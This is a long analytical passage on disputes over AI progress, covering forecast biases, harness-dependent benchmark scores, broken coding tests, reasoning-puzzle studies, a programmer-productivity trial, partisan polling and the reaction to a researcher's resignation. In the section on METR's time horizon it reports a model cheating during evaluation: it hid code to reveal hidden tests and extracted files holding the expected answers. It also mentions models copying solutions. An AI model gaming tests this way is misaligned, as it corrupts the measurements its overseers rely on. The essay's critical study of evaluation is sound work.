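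The choice of questions also makes forecasters seem to underestimate progress more than they do. A best-ever score can only rise. When the record on MATH was 6.9% and the forecast was 12.7%, the result could fall short of the forecast by at most about 6 points but could exceed it by 87. Test designers want new tests to be hard, so most tests start with scores near the bottom, which leaves more room for results to land above the forecast than below it.

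Counting only the forecasts that have already resolved causes a similar problem. Suppose forecasters expect ten milestones around 2030 and are right on average. By 2026, two or three may have come early, while the rest are still open. Judged only on the milestones reached so far, the forecasters will seem to have predicted too late every time. LEAP's question about Millennium Prize problems has this flaw, since it could resolve "yes" in any year but "no" only in 2040. The MATH forecasts and the survey for 2025 avoid it because they had fixed dates. An earlier analysis of AI questions on Metaculus even found weak evidence that people had expected more progress than occurred.

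Cotra pointed out that her list was also biased because she had chosen tasks partly for being easy to specify, and such tasks are easier for AI. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but it can't check in the same way whether a wedding was planned well, and most people's paid work is more like planning a wedding.

The evidence that people overestimate real-world effects is weak for a different reason, because much of it comes from famous remarks, such as Musk's about robotaxis and Hinton's about radiologists. The evidence on test scores comes from contests with rules, so comparing the two means comparing different people as well as different subjects. In the AI Digest survey, the same people forecast both. On real-world effects, they overestimated public concern but greatly underestimated revenue.

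Revenue is an imperfect measure of usefulness, because customers can pay for tools that later disappoint them. But it is a real effect of AI, and skeptics who predicted that customers would lose patience were wrong about revenue. AI may affect productivity, jobs and public opinion differently, so it makes more sense to judge forecasts of each effect separately.

In 2020 Cotra built a careful, detailed model of when AI would transform the economy, but it went wrong because of one bad number. According to a retrospective by Scott Alexander, quoted by a commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, she was close on spending and on the price of computing. But she assumed that better methods would make AI training 30% more efficient each year, whereas the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by about 4 and the second by 243. She had based her rate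 mainly on a study of an old image-recognition task, where researchers had already found most of the easy improvements. She had also said she was less sure of this rate than of any other part of the model.

LEAP may eventually provide a fairer comparison, because it asks the same people about programming tests, self-driving taxis and new drugs. Its taxi question is due to be settled in 2030 and its drug question in 2040.

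## Why measurements of AI do not settle the argument

Many forecasts were judged right or wrong by a score on some test, so a forecaster's record is only as reliable as the tests used to judge it. Two people who agree on a score can also disagree about what it shows. Sometimes one of them is mistaken, but often the tester had to choose between options that suit different purposes, and the two would have chosen differently.

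### How a score is made

Scoring a model requires a set of tasks, a particular version of the model, a limit on how much it may reason, and a way to grade the results. It also requires a harness, the software that passes instructions to the model, provides any tools, and determines how much of its earlier work the model can still see. An agent also needs a computer to work on, and most testers reach the model over the internet through a company that hosts it.

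Epoch AI, a research group that runs many such tests, has collected figures on how far some of these choices move a score.

| Choice | Test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the instructions, and how random the model's answers are | GPQA-Diamond, 198 multiple-choice science questions | Averages between 74% and 80% |
| Harness | SWE-bench Verified, 500 software repairs | Up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking |
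| Method of connecting to the model | tau-bench, simulated customer service | 23 percentage points, according to the developer MiniMax |

The spread in scores on GPQA-Diamond is much smaller than the other effects and may be due to chance, because a model that can answer 77% of such questions will often score three percentage points higher or lower on a set of 198.

Some differences in test scores come from technical faults. Some companies that host AI models cut answers short or return errors, and a tester may count these as wrong answers. Anthropic found that a brief jump in memory use can make a test machine shut down a program that would otherwise have succeeded.

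Even when a test has no faults, testers with different aims should choose different setups. Someone comparing companies should put every model in the same plain harness. Someone who wants to know the most a model can do, perhaps because they fear it, should use the best harness available. A skeptic and a proponent can therefore quote different scores for the same model and both be right.

### Two scores on one day

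ARC-AGI-3, a successor to the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, is a set of simple two-dimensional games without instructions. Players have to work out by trial and error what the controls do and how to win, and they score higher for using fewer moves. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the foundation that runs the test published two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company, a model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations to fit in the model's context window.

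| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored far better at the lowest effort setting with the adapter than at maximum effort without it. The 99.9% run also cost less ($18,817) than the 62.7% run ($26,098).

OpenAI had objected to the Standard harness more than a month before the launch. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games with that harness and 38.3% with the two features switched on. The harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and, in long games, its oldest moves too. The complaint is fair, since a person who forgot each plan after acting on it would also play badly. But ARC Prize has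 good reasons to keep its harness. It believes a future AGI should manage with its own notes, and a shared harness lets it compare different companies' models.

A business that plans to use Astra with these features should care more about its 99.9% score. Measuring how much Astra improved on Sol requires scores from the same harness, which are 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol. The comparison that spread was instead 99.9% against 7.8%, and TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had printed this comparison without a caveat. TNW adds that a rival model, Claude Opus 5, went from 30.2% to clearing every level in a harness Nvidia built. A near-perfect score therefore distinguishes Astra less than OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, might suggest when it says the model "saturates" the test.

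The human comparison is also easy to misread. ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, but OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. Astra may therefore have beaten a typical person in both harnesses, although it played a different set of games.

### When a model cheats

METR's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR gives the model software tasks, notes how long each takes a skilled person, and fits a curve on which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. In simplified form:

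chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how steeply the model's chance of success falls as t increases. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. A model with a ten-hour horizon may work for much less than ten hours, because the horizon is measured in the time a person needs.

The estimate becomes unstable when a model does well on the longest tasks in the set, because a few extra successes can add days to it. If b is 1 and those tasks take 8 hours, a model that completes half of them has a horizon of 8 hours. At 80% the horizon is 32 hours, and at 95% it is 152 hours.

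GPT-5.6 Sol did well on long tasks, but it cheated more than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task it hid code in a trial submission to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| How METR counts a cheating attempt | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
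|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

There are three ways to score a run in which a model cheats to get the answer, and each has a defect. Counting the run as a failure can make the model look too weak, because it might have been able to work out the answer. Counting it as a success makes the model look too strong. Excluding such runs left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

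Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours is roughly level with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. If horizons double every four months, the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours represents about a year and a half of progress. The same attempts could be used to argue that progress has stalled or that it has exploded. METR does not regard any of the figures as robust. It judged that Sol was probably not far beyond other leading models, based on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared.

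### Tests that mark correct answers wrong

SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 problems from real bugs in open-source software. A model gets the unfixed code and a description of the bug. Hidden tests, mostly written for the original human fix, then check whether the model's fix works.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In one, the hidden tests require a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description does not mention, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.

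The 82 problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. If nobody can solve them without inside knowledge, a flawless programmer would score about 84%. *AI 2027* forecast a score of 85% for 2025, and AI Digest's readers forecast 88%, so both forecasts may have been higher than any model could honestly have scored. The 84% ceiling is approximate because OpenAI described some of the flawed problems as extremely difficult rather than impossible.

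Other faults push scores up. The problems and their solutions are public, so models may have been trained on them. OpenAI found that Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's identification number, could reproduce details of the description and the fix. OpenAI's own GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible.

OpenAI therefore recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew that recommendation too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an AI-assisted review flagged 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, while human engineers flagged 249. OpenAI estimated that roughly 30% of the tasks were broken.

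The best models had nevertheless passed 80.3% of the tasks, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least 10 of those 80 percentage points came from broken ones. A broken task can be too easy, for example when its tests don't catch an incomplete repair. Models can also cheat. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

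Self-interest doesn't explain OpenAI's audits well. The company has an interest in blaming its models' failures on bad tests, but it also reported that memorized answers had inflated high scores, including its own models' scores.

### *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, researchers at Apple claimed to have found a limit to how well AI can reason. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose difficulty could be increased step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the minimum number of moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be near another agent unless their own agent is present. The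 other two puzzles used jumping checkers and stacked blocks.

Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 solved the smaller puzzles but failed almost completely beyond a certain size, which was about eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi. Near that point they began to reason less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Telling them the method didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Skeptics took the paper as proof that the models only imitate reasoning, and Gary Marcus asked in a headline whether it was "a knockout blow".

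#### The objections

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, crediting the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen correctly pointed out that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so Apple had marked models down for failing to solve impossible puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases in a revised version, but in their answer to critics they called them "less suitable for evaluating planning capabilities" instead of saying plainly that they had no solution.

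Lawsen also argued, less convincingly, that the models had stopped because the lists of moves were too long. Each move takes about ten tokens, or pieces of text, so a model with a limit of 64,000 tokens has room to list the moves for 12 disks. Eight disks need only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged that the failures came well before the limit, and suggested that the models were cutting their answers short anyway. But cutting an answer short doesn't explain an illegal move, and Apple found that with eight disks the first wrong move came after about 40 of the 255.

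Lawsen asked several models to write a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and in a small number of trials they did so with very high accuracy. Shojaee and colleagues answer that programs for well-known puzzles are probably in the training data, so testing models with tools and code reveals little about their reasoning. They have a point, but if a person could write the program and slipped while making 255 moves by hand, we would normally say that they understood the puzzle and were careless.

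A constant error rate can look like a sudden collapse. If a model gets each move right 99.5% of the time and never corrects a mistake, its chance of solving the Tower of Hanoi is 86% with five disks, 28% with eight and 0.6% with ten. But errors that accumulate over long solutions can't explain every failure, because the models also failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

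#### Later tests

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of Apple's puzzle tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, so length was no longer an obstacle, but the model still began to fail at about eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth endlessly. On River Crossing, the model reliably solved a case with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. These results largely support Apple's conclusion about the Tower of Hanoi, but they support its critics on the larger River Crossing puzzles.

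Results from newer models are mixed. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that Gemini 3.0 Pro did well at stacking blocks, even in a disguised version of the puzzle, and that the length of its reasoning grew in proportion to the length of the plan. But *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers nine puzzles and models as recent as GPT-5 Pro, still describes a sharp collapse in performance when a Tower of Hanoi puzzle gets too long for a model to keep track of the disks.

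These models therefore seem weak at long, exact procedures. Skeptics' broader conclusion, that such models can't reason, is much harder to defend now that later models have helped prove major theorems.

### The programmers who thought they were faster

A puzzle score can't show whether AI helps people do their jobs. In early 2025 METR tested this with 16 programmers who had spent years working on large open-source projects. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours each on average. METR randomly decided whether AI was allowed on each task. When it was allowed, most programmers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour and recorded their screens.

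It also asked the programmers and outside experts what effect they expected.

| Source | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Programmers' forecast | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate afterward | 20% less |
| METR's measurement | 19% more |

The 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% more time, so the size of the slowdown was uncertain. But the programmers believed that AI had saved them time, even though they had just done the work themselves. This is a good reason to distrust surveys in which workers report how many hours AI saves them, and it weakens the claims of companies that rely on such surveys.

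Skeptics cited the trial as evidence that AI's benefits to programmers were imaginary. Enthusiasts replied that more than half of the participants had never used Cursor before, that newer models were available by the time METR published in July, and that people who know a project well have the least to gain from help. These are sound objections to applying the result to all programmers, and METR had warned against doing so. But they don't explain the gap between how participants thought AI had affected their speed and the effect METR measured.

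METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Programmers who had taken part in the first trial finished 18% faster with AI, and newcomers finished 4% faster, though chance could explain either result. The experiment had also become hard to run, because some programmers would not join if they might have to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. AI would probably have helped most with those tasks, so the trial likely understated its benefit.

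In February 2026 METR announced that it would change the design and said AI was probably speeding programmers up more than it had a year earlier. The 19% slowdown is outdated as a measure of current AI, but METR's later figures are too uncertain to replace it with a precise speedup.

### What outsiders cannot check

Most people in the debate can't run such tests on the models that matter most. Companies use new models internally before they release them and decide who else may see them. For the evaluation of Sol, OpenAI gave METR the model's raw reasoning and an additional "railfree" version of the model. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement and had to let OpenAI's communications and legal staff approve its post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. It also says OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on confidential information, and that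 the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

It is even harder to check what companies report about AI's role in their own research. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. Outsiders can't examine the projects to check how many Claude led, yet the figure bears directly on whether AI is beginning to improve itself. Sincere accounts from staff would not settle the matter, because METR's first trial showed that people can misjudge how much AI helps them even on tasks they have just finished.

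Published scores may also describe a version that customers can't use. TNW reports that OpenAI changed five figures in its Astra launch post after publication. Sol's listed score on ExploitBench, a hacking test, rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, but the higher score came from a level of reasoning that OpenAI doesn't sell for that model. Astra's listed rate of false statements went from 4.2% to 2%, then back to 4.2%. The draft sent to journalists gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score at maximum effort, 98.6%, while the launch post used the slightly better score at high effort.

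The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy call it "benchmaxxing" when companies repeat tests under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI told Fortune that scores routinely change in the last hours before a launch. He suggested that companies say what changed whenever they revise a published figure. Readers can't currently tell whether a change came from manipulation or haste, and an explanation would help them in either case.

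### Where tests have narrowed the dispute

Companies seldom seem to invent their scores. Epoch AI compared developers' results on GPQA with those from its own runs and found that most matched closely. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, reports in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it reproduced OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.4. But a reproducible score can still come from a bad test, as the audit of SWE-bench Pro showed.

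Testers can also correct for faults once they know about them. Epoch AI explains in *SWE-bench Verified* that it blocks internet access and deletes each project's later history so that a model can't look up the human fix, but it now labels the test "Flawed". About 40% of the original problems in FrontierMath, the mathematics test, turned out to have errors, so when Epoch AI combines benchmarks into a single index, it rescales the old FrontierMath scores to make the highest attainable score count as 100%. If 40% of the problems are faulty, a raw score of 30% becomes 50%.

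Some claims are wrong whichever method the tester chooses. Even in the less favorable harness, the scores of OpenAI's models on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.4% to 7.8% to 62.7%, so a skeptic can't use that test to argue that progress has stopped. Sol's time horizon was probably at least five hours even when METR counted every cheating attempt as a failure, which rules out the claim that AI can only do coding tasks that take a person minutes.

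Astra scored 99.9% on ARC Prize's games, and some proponents call it AGI for that reason. ARC Prize, which designed the games and ran the tests, says it is "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world.

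## Money, politics and the press

Better tests of what AI can do help less when people badly want a particular answer. Someone whose savings are in AI shares, or whose job AI may take, has a reason to judge evidence less strictly when it suits them. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, and people can do it without noticing. Loyalty to a political side can have a similar effect. Most people learn about AI from the news, where journalists choose which experts to quote.

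Pressures from money, politics and the press are easier to allege than to measure. A poll can show that two groups differ, but commentators usually infer the reasons.

### Who gains from which belief

AI companies raise money by persuading investors that AI will be very powerful, and employees who own shares get richer if investors agree. Anthropic seems to see this as a risk to itself. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic's interviews include a question about putting the company's mission ahead of its future share price. A source told Axios that Dario Amodei had questioned whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons.

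Critics of AI have interests too. Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, a group of faculty and students at Boston University, describe them in an essay on motivated reasoning. Freelance writers are losing commissions, publishers are struggling with large numbers of machine-written submissions, and professors have had to redesign their courses. Intellectuals may also lose status if the knowledge they sell becomes cheap. The group argues that these interests make critics eager to condemn AI and careless about which arguments they use. Other writers then earn attention by supplying those arguments, in what the philosopher Dan Williams calls "a marketplace of rationalizations".

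Kumar and colleagues accuse the critics more of omission than of fabrication. Progressives often point out that chatbots spread disinformation, for instance, but seldom ask whether chatbots are more accurate than the sources they replace. The essay similarly suggests that company leaders Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Amodei probably believe their own predictions, but that the public should discount those predictions anyway.

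Kumar and colleagues also warn that a motive doesn't refute an argument. A farmer who opposes a road across his land has an obvious interest, but he may be right that the road will flood, and he may know more about it than anyone else. The same goes for a professor who has read hundreds of AI-written term papers. They therefore examine three common criticisms directly: that LLMs are too unreliable for serious work, that they damage the environment, and that companies built them on stolen writing and art. They find all three weaker than critics suppose, though they are less certain about the third. They take other worries more seriously, including lost skills, mass unemployment and extinction. Their environmental argument relies on how little energy a single text query uses, so it is a poor guide to the impact of agents that work for hours.

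Kumar and colleagues infer people's motives mainly from their jobs, but a job can also affect what a person knows. Translators may think poorly of machine translation because it threatens their income, or because they notice its mistakes. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to compare people who have the same information but different financial stakes.

In a 1995 experiment, economist Linda Babcock and colleagues gave pairs of people the same file about a lawsuit and randomly made one the plaintiff and the other the defendant. When people learned their role before reading the file, 28% of pairs failed to reach a settlement, compared with 6% when they learned it afterward. An interest assigned by chance minutes earlier was enough to change how people read the evidence. Careers and fortunes probably have a similar effect on the AI debate, but the experiment doesn't show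 how much of the disagreement comes from interests, or which side's judgment they distort more.

Interests are also a poor guide to what a particular person will say. Jensen Huang and Amodei both profit from AI, yet Huang opposes a slowdown and Amodei has called for the industry to pace itself. Singal, in *Will AI Kill You?*, argues that Huang has more reason than anyone to resist public alarm. That is a good reason not to treat him as a neutral judge. But no statement by either man could contradict the theory that Huang plays down the danger for money and Amodei plays it up for money. Singal, to his credit, discloses that he donates to effective altruism and knows some of the people who work on AI safety.

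### How far the parties differ

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats. Anderson and Bishop (2025) report in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* that the share of Democrats who were "more concerned than excited" about the growing use of AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 51% in June 2025. Among Republicans, the share fell nine points between 2023 and June 2025, to 50%. Worry about AI probably isn't a natural part of either party's outlook, since it shifted so fast in both.

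The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives newer figures from a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July 2026. The words in quotation marks come from the survey.

| Question | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the impact of artificial intelligence (AI) on the U.S." over ten years | Negative | 41% | 36% |
| AI's impact on "employment and jobs" over ten years | Negative | 66% | 50% |
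| AI's impact on "environmental protection and sustainability" over ten years | Negative | 58% | 37% |
| Whether government "has done too little, too much, or about the right amount" to regulate AI | Too little | 80% | 58% |
| "would you oppose or support the construction of new data centers in your area?" | Oppose | 69% | 54% |
| How often they used AI in the past month | Many times or almost every day | 33% | 34% |

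The parties differ most on regulation and the environment, which divided them long before ChatGPT. The five-point gap on AI's overall impact is small enough to be due to chance. Even on regulation, most Republicans gave the same answer as most Democrats. In a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans supported a formal government review of the most advanced models before their wide release, according to the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*

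People's expectations of AI differ more by how often they use it than by party. In the Annenberg survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. That gap is five times the gap between the parties. Using AI may reassure people, or people who dislike it may avoid it, and the survey does not show which.

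Democrats and Republicans can differ more in how they feel about AI than in what consequences they expect from it. The Washington Times (2026) reported an NBC News poll from February and March in which 46% of registered voters viewed AI negatively and 26% favorably. Among Democrats, 56% viewed it negatively and 20% favorably, while Republicans split evenly at 33% each.

The partisan division over AI is more complicated than headlines have suggested. Axios (2026) summarized its May poll with Harris as "GOP embraces AI over Dems", partly because 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had improved in the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats. But people whose opinion has improved can still have a low opinion of AI, and in the Annenberg survey a month or two later, 36% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative effect on the country while only 22% expected a positive one.

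In the Harris poll, OpenAI's 2024 reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats, and by 2026 the gap was 12 points. Anthropic's gap was only one point, although the company had angered the Trump administration that year by refusing to lift safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. So people don't seem to judge every AI company along party lines.

Trust in AI regulators may depend on who is in power. In March 2025, two months after Donald Trump returned to office, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 33% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. Many respondents were probably thinking more about who was in government than about AI.

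These polls were all taken before Coxon resigned. They measured people's hopes, fears and policy views, not their knowledge of what current AI systems can do. That makes them weak evidence for or against the most heated political accusation in the debate, that the left refuses to admit how capable AI has become.

### The charge that the left denies AI's abilities

In *The left is missing out on AI*, published in Transformer in February 2026, the journalist Dan Kagan-Kans accused four left-wing magazines of mistaking a description of how chatbots work for proof that they can't do much. He quoted The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and n+1, which all described chatbots as machines that rearrange or predict text and lack real intelligence. n+1 also predicted in fall 2025 that AI's rapid improvement would stall. Within weeks, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a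 much stronger model.

Kagan-Kans traces the idea to Emily Bender and her co-authors, who called language models "stochastic parrots" in 2021. Bender has argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot, even in principle, learn its meaning. If she is right, no improvement in performance could show that a model understands anything. Kagan-Kans thinks many people who repeat the slogan mistake this philosophical position for a finding about what the models can do.

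Jesse Singal made a similar charge of "denialism on the left". In *A Response To Critics Of My AI Article*, he argues that Bender and her co-author Alex Hanna let moral outrage about AI color their judgment of how useful it is. He also apologizes for describing librarians' work too flippantly while criticizing Bender, and says he made the same kind of mistake.

Bender answered an earlier version of the charge in January, in *Resistance Isn't Denialism* (Bender, 2026). She writes that critics like her reject the terms on which companies want to hold the discussion, and prefer to talk about labor, data and corporate power. She denies that these critics are frightened or ignorant. She also refuses to design hard tests for AI, because she doesn't consider it her job to help companies improve or advertise their products.

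That is a fair defense of choosing one's own subject, since nobody has to test software for OpenAI before objecting to how the company treats workers. But Bender and Hanna also claim in their book, *The AI Con*, that AI won't replace people's jobs and will only make those jobs worse. That is a prediction about what AI can do, and anyone who makes such a prediction needs to keep up with test results, whoever runs the tests.

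The writer Osita Nwanevu told Singal that it matters whether AI really thinks, because that affects whether it can be a doctor or only a doctor's tool. Singal answered that AI's effect on jobs depends on which tasks it does as well as paid workers do, whatever happens inside it. Singal seems right about tasks that an employer can check, such as translation. Nwanevu's point is stronger for jobs where someone must take responsibility for a decision, though even there a definition of thinking may not settle the question.

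Freddie deBoer, another left-wing writer, asked whether it is "denialism" to point out that Amodei's predictions keep failing, that models still invent facts, or that productivity statistics show no boom. Most of these are factual claims that may be right or wrong, and calling them all denial makes it easy to avoid checking them.

Brian Merchant, whom Benjamin Riley counts among the neo-Luddites, replied to Kagan-Kans in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. He pointed to polls showing concern about AI, successful campaigns against data centers, and the popular strikes by actors and screenwriters in 2023. This is good evidence that the left has engaged with AI and won support, but it doesn't resolve the complaint about accuracy, because a movement can persuade the public with a wrong account of the technology.

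The most useful testimony may come from Catherine Bracy, a progressive organizer who mostly agrees with the left's critics. In *The Critics are Right*, she writes that anyone who works on AI policy on the left has to admit that the dismissive view is widespread there. She also thinks the dispute over AI's abilities matters little politically, because AI is already changing society.

The evidence shows that several influential left-wing publications have made weak or outdated claims about AI, but not how common such claims are across the left. Kagan-Kans and Singal chose their examples and didn't count articles or compare them systematically with right-wing ones. Kagan-Kans exempts many left-of-center politicians and general newspapers from his criticism. Ordinary Democrats use AI about as often as Republicans do and are more likely to say they have heard a good deal about it.

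Versions of the charge can also go out of date. The newsletter writer Max Read recounts that early in 2025 the statistician Nate Silver called the left "totally out to lunch" on AI and noted that Senator Bernie Sanders had tweeted about it only once, in passing. By spring 2026 Sanders was hosting a panel called "The Existential Threat of AI", which Bender and Hanna (2026) mocked in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* as part of his "descent into doomerism". Some people on the left now think AI might kill everyone, while others think that idea is marketing.

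Some of the division may come from where people work. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, told Kagan-Kans that researchers who expect rapid progress have tended to move to companies, which have the computing power they need. The academics who remain are then more skeptical on average, and people who trust universities more than corporations hear mostly from them. This could happen even if nobody reasoned dishonestly. But the evidence for such a gap is mixed, since the monthly expert panel found almost no difference between the forecasts of computer scientists and those of people in industry.

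### Coxon's resignation in the news

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic at 27, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge collections of text. In a thread on X, he accused both companies of racing toward self-improving superintelligence. He also wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade ends.

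Coxon was well placed to report what his colleagues said, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, confirmed it in public. Alignment means getting an AI's goals to match what people want. IBTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes Hubinger as admitting that "we do not yet have a plan" to achieve this for superintelligence. His admission is important because his job is to find such a plan.

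Coxon had less evidence for his claims about Anthropic as a whole. He told the magazine WIRED that the "consensus" inside the company was that the next year or two would be "crunch time for humanity". But he had worked there for only four months, and people often misjudge what others in their field believe. His statement that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything" was a forecast, and his work on pretraining could not give him direct knowledge of what systems would be able to do in 2030.

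The press sometimes blurred these differences. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over ‘out of control’ AI fears* presented the claim about extinction by the end of the decade as Coxon's own warning, although his post attributed the belief to the people building AI. The difference matters because a survey could show whether AI company staff hold that belief, but nobody can yet check whether it is right. Coxon does share the fear, but he told CNN that current models pose no extinction risk because they aren't intelligent enough to outwit people to that extent. Hubinger made the same qualification.

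#### His shares

The day after he resigned from Anthropic, Coxon responded to the suspicion that he was advertising the company. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that employees receive their first shares after six months and that he had left two months before then, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI.

Coxon left before the shares vested, which makes a marketing stunt for Anthropic less likely. The OpenAI shares are harder to interpret, because an accusation of recklessness might lower their value while talk of AI's enormous power might raise it. Giving up money is evidence that Coxon is sincere, but Coxon could still be wrong about the future.

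In the same interview, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that a race would eventually force companies to skip steps in overseeing their models. That fear is a narrower complaint than his statement that neither company was acting responsibly, though the two are compatible if he considers joining the race irresponsible in itself.

#### Praise and ridicule

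Axios reported on September 9 that Coxon's post had over 115 million views, and by September 25 it had 173 million. X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so far fewer people will have read it. Television interviewers and national newspapers sought him out. Gizmodo mocked him in the headline *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*, but also reported that he didn't stand to profit from Anthropic's valuation.

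Some commentators tried to discredit Coxon through his job, including with false claims about his career that Gary Marcus corrected. In Prospect's essay, the science writer Philip Ball makes a milder version of this mistake when he calls Coxon a junior researcher and says that he and Hubinger "might be mere foot soldiers". The phrase fits Hubinger poorly, since he leads alignment science at one of the top AI companies.

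### Attacks on people who warn about AI

A wider backlash began within days. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, an article for the newsletter Model Republic, Johnston (2026) used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts that promoted attacks on AI safety advocates. He sorted the tweets into nine types, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left" and criticizing the testing organization METR. All nine became much more common immediately after Coxon resigned.

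Many of the accounts making these attacks had ties to the AI industry, political groups that oppose regulation, or the White House. Johnston names the political groups Leading The Future and Innovation Council Action, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of this advocacy. The White House reposted a Pentagon account's post saying that America wants "Americanism, not effective altruism". Johnston also found prominent attackers with no known industry ties, including some on the left who dismiss safety fears as hype.

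Johnston is a party to this dispute because he founded the Midas Project, which campaigns over AI companies' safety practices. He concedes that many well-funded organizations promote warnings about AI and also deserve skepticism. But he argues that those who accuse these organizations of running a paid influence campaign fit that description just as well.

Johnston's data show that hostile posts surged and that many came from people with something to gain, but they are weaker evidence of coordination. Everyone who cared about AI had more to post about after the resignation, so attacks could have risen tenfold while remaining the same share of the conversation. His sample can't show that share because he searched for accounts promoting the attacks. A matching count of posts defending Coxon would help, and shared instructions or payments for particular posts would be much stronger evidence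 of a campaign.

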